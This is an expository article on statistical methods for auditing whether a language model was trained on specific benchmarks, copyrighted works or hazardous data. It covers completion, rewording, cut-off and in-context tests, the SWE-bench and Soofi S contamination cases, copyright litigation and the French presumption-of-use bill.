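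One remedy is to choose the score on one half of the texts and test it on the other half, as dataset inference does. Another is to include the search in a permutation test. The auditor puts all the scores on a common scale, finds the largest gap between suspect and comparison texts across the scores, and repeats the search after every shuffle. The p-value is exact if the texts are exchangeable. The test also accounts for the correlation between scores. If the 20 scores are almost identical, searching over them barely raises the p-value, whereas Bonferroni would still multiply the smallest p-value by 20.

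Selection also happens across audits. If 100 rights holders independently test an innocent developer at the 1% level, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a positive result. A rights holder with a positive result may have run only that one test, and those with negative results have little reason to publish them.

A developer that wants a negative result can run several tests and publish only one that found nothing. Suppose five independent tests each have 80% power to detect hazardous texts in the training data. If the developer did train on those texts, there is still a 67% chance that at least one test will find nothing. Anyone evaluating a negative result therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran and the power of each.

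## Tests that use only a model's answers and benchmark scores

An auditor who can't get a model's token probabilities can still use its written answers and benchmark scores. Tests based on this evidence need a null distribution, just as tests based on loss do. The auditor has to know how often a model that has never seen a question can reproduce its ending, or how far such a model's score falls when the questions are reworded. Most published methods assume these values instead of measuring them.

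### Restoring the rest of an item

A completion test gives the model the beginning of a benchmark item and checks how closely its continuation matches the real ending. Models often reproduce short endings they have never seen. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) gives the example of "two cups on the table", which a model could produce from memory or because it is ordinary English. Even ten-token endings are too short to rule this out. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

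*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often the test goes wrong on mathematics benchmarks. Anand cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words and had seven open models continue the text. A continuation is an exact match if it starts with the real ending. A looser criterion flags a problem if the ROUGE-L score is 0.75 or more. ROUGE-L ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

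The suspected benchmark was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. To measure false positives, Anand used the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American school competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but three of the models may have been trained on the 2025 problems. The table shows the share of problems flagged by ROUGE-L after a 60% cut. "Specific" flags are those that remain after a comparison with other model families.

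| Model | MATH-500, all | At most 8 words left | At least 25 words left | MATH-500, specific | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.6% | 20.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6% | 13.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 17.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
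| Olmo-3-7B | 8.0% | 11.8% | 0% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Endings of at most eight words produced between 49% and 73% of the flags, depending on the model. Cutting a problem 60% of the way through leaves an ending this short in 36% of MATH-500 problems, and cutting at 80% does so in 73%. With the 80% cut, even exact matching flagged 8.6% of all AIME results and 6.2% of those for 2026. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the cut.

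Exact matching gave no false positives at 40% or 60%. Anand puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at 0.9%, based on 420 model-problem pairs. But these pairs come from seven models completing the same 60 problems, and if the models tend to succeed on the same ones, the limit is closer to 6%. The AIME rates also don't apply directly to MATH-500, whose problems differ in length and style.

Stock phrases seemed a likely cause of the false flags. "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data. Anand therefore compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length, and kept a flag only if the continuation matched the right ending better than it matched 99% of the others. He had predicted before the experiment that this would remove at least 30% of the flags, but it removed 21% of the 384. A model can pass this check without having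 seen the problem, because the beginning often determines the ending, as when the last words ask for a quantity that the problem has already defined.

Other models' continuations of the same problem are a better baseline. Anand calls a flag specific if the model scores at least 0.75 while the median score of models from other families is below 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B had specific flags on 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% of MATH-500 problems at the three cuts, and no model outside the Qwen2.5 family exceeded 3.4%. This is good evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen some of these problems or close copies. The comparison doesn't yield a p-value, because a model that is unusually good at predicting mathematical prose would also get specific flags. It also misses problems that every family has trained on.

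The test also seems to miss some models' exposure to benchmark problems. An earlier study that Anand cites found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly after a 60% cut. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that model, restored only 2.6%. Fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the problems without removing the advantage of having seen them.

Olmo 3's flags had no visible connection to exposure either. Anand searched the previous OLMo's training data for a 15-word passage from each problem, since Olmo 3's own data had no searchable index. The test flagged Olmo 3 on 1 of the 28 problems whose passage appeared in ordinary web text and on 16 of the 163 whose passage did not appear anywhere in the data searched.

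### Scores on rewritten questions

Another test compares a model's scores on a benchmark and on a reworded version of it. A model that has memorised the benchmark should do worse on the reworded version, but that version may also be harder. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for the difference in difficulty by testing reference models on both versions.

Suppose the tested model scores 60% on the rewritten version. If the reference models' results show that 60% there corresponds to 37% on the original, the expected score is 37%. A real score of 72% is then 35 points too high. In general, the excess is

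$$\delta = S_D(M) - F_D^{-1}\!\left(F_{\text{ref}}(S_{\text{ref}}(M))\right)$$

where *S* is the score of model *M* on the original benchmark *D* or the rewritten one, and *F* gives the share of reference models that score no higher. ConStat fits a smooth curve to this relationship. It gets a p-value by bootstrapping, which means drawing the questions and reference models again at random, with repeats, and recalculating the excess each time.

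This null distribution accounts for the choice of questions and reference models, but not for the possibility that the tested model works differently from every reference model. Phi-2's score on GSM8K was 36 points higher than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark (p < 0.0001). Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused this gap. GSM8K lets the model reason before it answers, while MathQA requires it to choose an option immediately.

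ConStat also isn't designed to prove that a model was trained on particular data. It defines contamination as a high score that doesn't carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause. Three leading models on a public leaderboard in 2024 scored about 9 points higher on GSM8K than their scores on newly generated questions of the same kind would suggest. Their makers could have produced this excess by trying many combinations of existing models and keeping the one with the best score.

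In a controlled experiment with 61 fine-tuned models, ConStat detected 98% of the cases when the comparison used new questions. Every model had trained on the benchmark or a paraphrase of it, so the experiment measured the test's power but not its false positive rate. The 2024 results for public models, such as an excess of 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, are now mainly of historical interest. An auditor of a current model would need current reference models, because a curve fitted to weak models does not reliably predict scores above theirs.

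*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) compares the model's confidence, instead of its accuracy, on original and reworded questions. After each answer, the auditor asks the model whether that answer is correct and takes the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The method therefore needs probabilities for the model's output, but not for the benchmark text. A paired t-test then checks whether confidence is higher on the original questions.

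The t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed and, more importantly, that a model not trained on the benchmark would be no more confident on the original questions than on the reworded ones. If the program that rewords the questions makes them clumsier, the second assumption fails, and adding questions makes the false result more statistically significant. The evidence for that assumption comes from one benchmark, WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the test gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.92 for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. After the models were trained on the answers to 1,000 questions, it gave 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on those questions.

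On six popular benchmarks and ten models, 24 of the 60 p-values were below 0.05, when chance would produce about three. Training on the benchmarks could explain this, but so could poor rewording of the questions. A benchmark's owner could rule out the second explanation by choosing at random which of two wordings to publish.

The same WMDP experiment included an older completion test, which compares a model's continuations with and without the benchmark's name in the prompt. It gave p-values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.001 for the two original models, although both predate WMDP. The benchmark's name, or the fuller instructions that accompany it, can evidently change a continuation even when the model hasn't memorized the benchmark.

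### Scores before and after a cut-off date

If a model answers older questions better than those published after its training data ends, many researchers take the drop as a sign of contamination. This assumes that both sets of questions are equally hard and that nothing else the model learned gives it an advantage on the older ones. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the drop also depends on who wrote the questions.

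They had a language model write 1,643 reasoning questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, and tested eight models with different cut-off dates. Accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points on average after the cut-off. When they blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection of papers, accuracy mostly fell. They also rewrote questions about dated events from Wikipedia without changing the answer options:

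| Source | Model | Change after the cut-off, words taken from the source | Change after the cut-off, questions written or rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | o4-mini | −0.7 | +3.7 |
| arXiv papers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 | +5.1 |
| arXiv papers | Llama 4 Scout | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Wikipedia events | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia events | GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| Wikipedia events | GPT-4o mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |

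The changes are in percentage points, and the last column gives the physics results for the arXiv papers. Several changes are small, and the models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. The rise after the cut-off may have occurred because later papers led to easier questions. But a third experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the drop disappeared when a model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions.

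A model whose score doesn't drop may therefore still have been trained on the data. Zhang, Dev and colleagues also used 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data to estimate which training documents had influenced its answers most. The source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases for the fill-in-the-blank questions and in 17.5% for the generated questions.

A drop also doesn't prove that the model trained on the benchmark. A model may fill in the blanks of an older abstract because it learned the field's vocabulary from other papers of the time. Testing two models with different cut-offs on the same questions would help. If later questions are harder, both models should get worse at the same date, whereas a drop caused by training should start at each model's own cut-off. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell whether a model had trained on the questions or on other text from the same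 period.

### Examples from the same dataset as context

CoDeC, the third method in Zarzecki and colleagues' trials, looks at how a model reacts to examples. It needs token probabilities, but it requires no comparison set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict the next item, by showing the format and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the dataset already knows these, and the example may disrupt what it has memorised. The score for *N* items is the share that the example makes harder to predict:

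$$\text{CoDeC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\ell(x_i \mid c_i) > \ell(x_i)\right]$$

Here *cᵢ* is another item from the same dataset, placed before *xᵢ*, and ℓ is the average loss on *xᵢ*.

A score of 50% can't serve as the null value. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, while some very varied ones reach 60% because a random example from them is little more than noise. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. An auditor can calculate a confidence interval for the score, but it accounts only for variation in which items and examples were drawn. It doesn't show what a model that wasn't trained on the dataset would have scored.

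In the main experiment, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for loss alone. The training datasets were parts of large corpora, and the unseen ones were benchmarks, news and websites from after the cut-off. This result shows that CoDeC can recognise a familiar kind of data. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia on some MMLU questions, the CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions that the model had not seen. Training on altered versions of the questions had the same effect.

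CoDeC therefore can't show which part of a benchmark a developer used, which matters because developers may legitimately train on the part published for training. In Zarzecki and colleagues' trials, it flagged OLMo 2 7B on the GSM8K test questions, which the developers had held back from training, but not on the training questions they had used. CoDeC is also sensitive to formatting. Adding labels such as "Question:" that were absent during training lowers the score, even for data the model has seen.

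### Training on equivalents of the questions

A test that detects related data may be more useful to a benchmark maker than one that looks for exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for the closest matches to each question, and had a language model judge which matches were duplicates.

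The researchers found at least one duplicate for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The MBPP result is unsurprising, since tasks such as flattening a nested list appear in many collections of code. The CodeForces figure is sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a problem counts if even one of 100 possible matches is wrongly accepted. If the judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of them, false matches alone would produce the 76% figure. The judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates that the researchers had labelled by hand, though a stronger model then rechecked the matches. The judge also missed some real duplicates.

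Standard filters remove little of this kind of data. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark as a control. MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories, and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent, using regenerated stories for MuSR and paraphrases for ZebraLogic as the duplicates:

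| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half / unseen half | Duplicates: seen half / unseen half | Control before / after duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3 / 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

On MuSR, duplicates raised accuracy by 20 points on both halves. An auditor who compared the two halves would find no difference and might conclude that the model had not trained on anything related. ConStat's comparison with reworded questions would probably fail too, because the gain does not depend on the wording. A different benchmark for the same skill can reveal the problem, but only if the model does well enough on it. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the MuSR control, so a gain was unlikely to show up there.

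The effect varies widely between benchmarks. Paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic, although Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that benchmark by mistake. On MBPP, the control improved by 12 points, which looks more like learning to program than learning something specific to the benchmark. Some of the gain on MuSR may also come from the training answers, which contained reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model.

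A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication, based on the researchers' estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. They included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories in a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, so duplicates made up 5% of the set. After ten passes, accuracy on unseen stories was 11.4 points higher than without duplicates for Olmo 3 (*p* = 0.037), 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Olmo 3, the gap appeared only after the fifth pass, partly because the model without duplicates got worse. The duplication rate also comes from MBPP, whose tasks are much simpler than MuSR's, because the search found no duplicates of MuSR.

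### Long verbatim recall

If a model recites a long passage, an auditor can prove exposure without fitting a null distribution, and only has to defend an upper limit on how predictable the passage is. Suppose that a model that had never seen a 50-token passage would still have a 50% chance of guessing each token, which is generous for most prose. It would produce the whole passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Even over a million attempts, the probability of a single success by chance would be about one in a billion.

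Reproducing a long passage doesn't prove that a model was trained on it, because the passage may be predictable. If each token has a probability of 99%, a model will produce all 50 tokens of a passage 61% of the time. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models could still continue a list of American presidents with their terms of office, or a row of dates, after a filter had removed training text based on matches of only five tokens. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for passages that OLMo-2-1B could recite and found many software licences and other boilerplate. When a passage might be predictable, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* recommends measuring how likely the model is to produce comparable passages that it did not train on.

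A model may also recite text that it learned from a source other than the one being tested, such as a famous paragraph quoted in reviews or a benchmark question posted on a forum. Passages that nobody quotes and errors that occur in only one edition are therefore better evidence. The auditor must also make sure that the model can't search the web and that the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

SWE-bench Verified shows how these doubts arise in practice. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from a public Python project, and the reference answer is the fix that the project adopted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference fixes, so another model checked that it had not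 revealed too much, and staff reviewed the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce the fix or specific wording for some tasks.

The published examples differ in strength as evidence. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix, which a good programmer could have written from the same hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from the project's earlier public code. Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's identifier and produced details of the task description, the changed expressions and the correct line numbers. That is hard to explain without exposure to the fix, but the identifier contains the number of the corresponding GitHub page, so the model could have learned the fix from that page without seeing the benchmark.

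Tasks with unfair tests provided further evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An arbitrary name like this works as an accidental canary, although here the model could have learned it from Django's public release notes.

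A developer that wants to measure programming ability has little need to know exactly where a model was exposed to a fix, because the exposure gives the model an advantage either way. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and weaker signs of exposure and no complete fix. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

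A model's failure to recite a text is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Developers may train models not to recite protected works, and Hayes and colleagues' results showed that most training leaves a trace too faint to appear in an answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared passages from books with a matched book outside the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. For some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of the model generating a passage was enough to indicate memorisation. An auditor can detect such a passage from token probabilities but could never sample enough answers to find it.

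## Running an audit of a benchmark, a copyrighted work or hazardous data

A benchmark maker, a rights holder and a safety evaluator can all follow the same protocol. The order of the steps matters, because many false accusations start with a choice the auditor made after seeing the scores.

1. Define "trained on". The auditor decides whether only exact copies count, or also the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. The definition should also state the unit (one question, one document or a whole collection) and the stages of training it covers.
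2. Fix the null hypothesis, score, comparison set, test, threshold and sample size before querying the model. A rank test suits texts with random marks, the order test suits a benchmark file in random order, and a permutation test suits randomly withheld texts. Lodging the plan with a third party shows that nobody changed it later.
3. Check whether a classifier without access to the model can separate the suspect texts from the comparison texts. If it can, the comparison set is unusable. Passing the check does not prove exchangeability. Even with 1,000 texts on each side, chance alone moves the classifier's AUC by about 0.013, so a real difference of 0.516 against 0.5 can easily go unnoticed, and dataset inference can turn a difference of that size into a p-value of 0.1.
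4. Run the test on models that cannot have seen the data, such as those that developers finished before the texts existed. Passing a few of these negative controls proves little. Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent models without a single false positive, and several sizes of one model family are not independent.
5. Run the test on models known to have seen the data. An open model with a searchable training corpus is the best positive control. An auditor can also fine-tune a model on the texts, but this makes the test look too powerful, because the exposure is recent and usually repeated.
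6. Measure power by dose, meaning the number of times the training data contain the text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models with up to 344 million parameters on web data containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. They studied the effect on benchmark performance, but the same design would show how often a membership test succeeds at each dose. That figure also has an uncertainty. A test that detects training in 16 of 20 runs has a measured power of 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%.
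7. Correct for every test, including those on scores, prompts and models that the auditor later dropped. Bonferroni suits an audit in which one false accusation is too many, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of flagged documents. An auditor who wants to stop early needs e-values.
8. Report the size of the effect and its uncertainty along with the p-value. Readers also need the results of both kinds of control, the power at each dose and the number of tests.

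An auditor whose comparison set fails may look for another, but must choose it without looking at the audited model's scores. Otherwise, the auditor could keep searching until a set gives a significant result.

### A benchmark with withheld questions

A benchmark maker can create the comparison set before release. Suppose they write and check 2,000 questions, publish 1,000 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. A permutation test of the difference in the model's loss between the two halves is then exact.

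An auditor without token probabilities can compare accuracy between the halves instead, but this test has less power. If the model answers about 60% of the questions correctly, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level then has 80% power to detect a gain of about 5.4 points.

This comparison can miss training on semantic duplicates, as the MuSR experiment showed. Testing a model through a company's interface also reveals the withheld questions to that company, so the benchmark's maker should use the questions in batches and treat each batch as published once it has been used.

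### The rephrased GPQA questions

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and published much of its training data. People who examined one of the datasets, QA-base, found rephrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in a revision of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

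The consortium had designed QA-base to contain paraphrases of the training questions of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. GPQA has no training questions, but its only file has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The consortium's software chose files by their labels, so it included GPQA's questions. The same mistake let in questions from TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

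Nobody noticed during training, although the consortium was tracking benchmark scores. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers, while the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose by 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues write that heavily diluted paraphrases produce slow gains that look just like real improvement. Some of the GPQA gain may be real, but measuring how much would take a second training run without the rephrased questions.

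Comparing Soofi S with a similar model might have raised suspicion of contamination. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), it beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead was only about one point on MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge, which also contain science questions. But it also led by 15.4 points on Minerva-500, a mathematics benchmark that was not among the four affected, so a large lead on one benchmark was weak evidence of contamination.

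Most tests based on a model's outputs would also have worked poorly. The order test doesn't detect training on paraphrases, and a model trained on paraphrases has little original text to reproduce, unlike the models in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and published a corrected dataset. To address the cause, it also replaced selection by label with a list of approved files for each dataset. Screening the training data for n-grams shared with the benchmarks would probably miss much of the same material, especially the German translations.

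The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a consortium member, confirmed the model's results on test data that it had deliberately withheld. This supports the claims about the model's general ability but does not show what the GPQA score would have been without the contamination.

### What a test adds in a copyright case

In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents and data from the other before trial, a procedure called discovery. If the rights holder's experts can search the training data, a statistical test adds little. Often the defendant doesn't dispute the use. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI, and note that the defendants in the cases about training concede that their training data contained copies and defend this as fair use.

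A test is more useful before discovery, when a rights holder is deciding whether to bring a claim, or later if the developer's records are incomplete. It can also detect training on a work that the model never reproduces. But proof of training does not settle whether the training was lawful. Lemley and Cooper cite two American rulings from 2025 that found such training to be fair use, and one that rejected this defence for a legal research service, mainly because the service was meant to compete with the copyright owner's.

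Verbatim output can support the separate claim that the model itself contains a copy of the work. Courts disagree about such claims. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. American courts have not yet ruled on the question.

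Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract the work from the model's output. They expect this because a model's weights store statistical relationships, which may or may not lead it to produce the text. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he formerly represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, and says he had no clients as of July 2026.

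On this account, a membership test cannot show that a model contains a copy, however low the p-value. LiRA, one such test, detected texts that Hayes and colleagues' models would rarely reproduce. A rights holder who claims that a model contains a copy should instead report the prompts, the number of attempts and how much of the work the model reproduced.

### The French bill on presumed use

France has no equivalent of American discovery. A bill that Senator Laure Darcos introduced in December 2025 would help rights holders by shifting the burden of proof. In a civil case, the court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication related to the system's development, deployment or output "makes such use plausible" (translated in Music Business Worldwide's *A bill in France would force AI firms to prove they didn’t*). The provider could rebut the presumption with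 evidence.

The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on legislation, reviewed the bill in March 2026 in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026). According to the law firm Dreyfus, it found the presumption compatible with European law, subject to conditions that included protecting trade secrets, limiting the rule to civil cases and replacing "exploitation" with the more neutral "use". The Senate adopted the new wording in its *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), which it passed unanimously on 8 April.

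The bill then stalled in the National Assembly. Deputies ran out of time to debate it in June (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale : le non-examen de la PPL Darcos*). On 18 November the Assembly's cultural affairs committee approved a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale : l'amendement de compromis voté en commission*). The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but again ran out of time (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*). As of 20 November, the Assembly had not voted on the bill and it was not law.

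Supporters' main argument is that the developer knows what is in the training data and the rights holder does not. According to a summary by the Sénat, the bill aims to correct this imbalance and encourage the two sides to negotiate licences. A coalition of 81 French cultural and media organisations adds that the presumption would make the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act effective in practice. Dreyfus stresses that the presumption covers only whether a provider used a work. A provider could still win by showing that it had a licence or that an exception to copyright applied.

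Critics object that the presumption would be too easy to trigger. The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni, in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), points out that similarity between a work and a model's output could be enough, and that works of the same genre or period nearly always resemble each other. Thevenot's proposed amendment to the bill, *Amendement N°AC15* (2026), would have required several serious and consistent indications. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *C’est Presumé*, objects that the bill treats distinct kinds of evidence as a single trigger. These kinds of evidence can differ greatly in strength. For example, Dreyfus's list of possible indications includes both an output bearing the work's signature or watermark and the developer's purchase of licences for some category of content.

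The low threshold would be a practical problem with statistical tests, because some rights holders who test an innocent developer's model will get a positive result by chance. If a test has 12% power and a 5% false positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds that the work was used by only 2.4. With the same power and a 0.1% false positive rate, it multiplies them by 120. A court could reasonably accept the stricter result as an indication of use and reject the weaker one, but the bill sets no such standard. Many rights holders would also rely on comparison sets that fail the classifier check, which would make their p-values meaningless.

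Rudoni's other main objection is that a provider cannot prove that it did not use a particular work, because a model has billions of parameters. The parameters cannot provide that proof, but a provider that kept its training data can search the data instead. The objection is stronger for a provider that discarded the data or bought them from a supplier with poor records. Rudoni also notes that the bill leaves "use" undefined. If a provider's search found only a review that quotes the work, neither side would know whether that rebuts the presumption or confirms it.

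He adds that the presumption would be unnecessary because a claimant can already ask the court to appoint an expert. That depends on whether the developer kept the training data and whether the expert gets access to them. Industry groups have warned that some models could leave the French market, but they did not name any of these models, according to *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026).

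In March 2026 the European Parliament recommended a narrower rule, which would presume use only if a model's provider failed to meet its transparency obligations. A provider could avoid the presumption by disclosing what it used. Under the French bill, even a provider with good records would have to answer every plausible claim.

### Testing a claim that hazardous data were absent

When a developer says it removed hazardous material from its training data, an audit needs evidence that the material was absent, rather than present. Finding no sign of training supports the developer's claim only if the test would probably have detected training on that material.

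The factor by which a non-significant result raises the odds that the data were absent is

$$\frac{1-\text{false positive rate}}{1-\text{power}}$$

If a test has a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 12%, a negative result is 0.95/0.88, or 1.08, times as likely when the model was not trained on the data as when it was. An evaluator who had considered absence and presence equally likely would now put the probability of absence at 52%.

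| Power | Factor for a non-significant result | Probability of absence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.08 | 52% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 95 | 99% |

The test's power has to be calculated for the relevant number of copies in the training data. A test that almost always detects ten copies may detect one copy only 12% of the time, and even one copy of a hazardous protocol may matter.

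An *equivalence test* addresses absence more directly by reversing the null hypothesis. The evaluator first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest effect of training that they want to rule out. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least Δ, and the evaluator rejects it only if the data show that the effect is smaller. For *n* independent pairs of suspect and comparison texts, with an average gap *d̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the condition at the 5% level is approximately

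$$\bar d + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} < \Delta$$

Suppose the suspect texts have an average loss 0.002 nats per token lower than their partners, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.2 and the margin is 0.01. With 400 pairs, an ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the left side is 0.018, so an effect larger than the margin remains possible. With 2,500 pairs, the left side is 0.0086, so the evaluator can rule out an average effect of 0.01 or more.

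That still does not show that the developer used none of the texts. In OLMo 2, a single exposure added 0.022 nats per token to the gap. If the effect were the same here, training on one in ten of the suspect texts would produce an average gap of about 0.002, well within the margin. A developer could also hide a real effect by supplying comparison texts that were unusually easy to predict.

An evaluator can plant positive controls to learn what size of effect to expect. Before training, the evaluator prepares 200 harmless documents that resemble the suspect texts in length and style, and draws 100 of them at random. The developer includes these 100 in the training data, some once and others several times. The evaluator then runs the same test on the planted documents and the hazardous ones. If the test detects the planted documents only when they appeared at least eight times, a negative result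 for the hazardous texts is evidence that they did not appear eight or more times, but only weak evidence that they did not appear once.

The planted documents must go through the same later stages of training as everything else. If the developer then trains the model to unlearn hazardous topics, the hazardous texts may lose their traces while the harmless planted ones keep theirs, which would make the test seem more powerful than it was.

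An evaluator can also test the filter with harmless decoys that it should remove. If the evaluator adds 300 decoys to the raw data and the filter removes them all, its miss rate for documents of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The filter could still miss documents in another language or an unusual format more often.

### Why low capability is weak evidence of absence

Asking the model questions about the hazardous subject is easier than obtaining a null distribution, but a low score does not show that the hazardous data was absent from training. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such questions or to unlearn the answers, or the evaluator may have used poor prompts. A small model may also have seen the material once and learned too little from it to answer.

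Filtering experiments give better evidence because the researchers control the data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats, then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning these models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models withstood this far longer than models with the usual post-training safeguards.

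The more slowly a model relearns hazardous knowledge, the more likely it is that the knowledge was missing rather than only suppressed. But to know what counts as slow, an evaluator needs similar models trained with and without the material, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained themselves. Even a model that relearns slowly may have been trained on a few hazardous documents that the filter missed. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine may be able to do things that it didn't learn from its training data.

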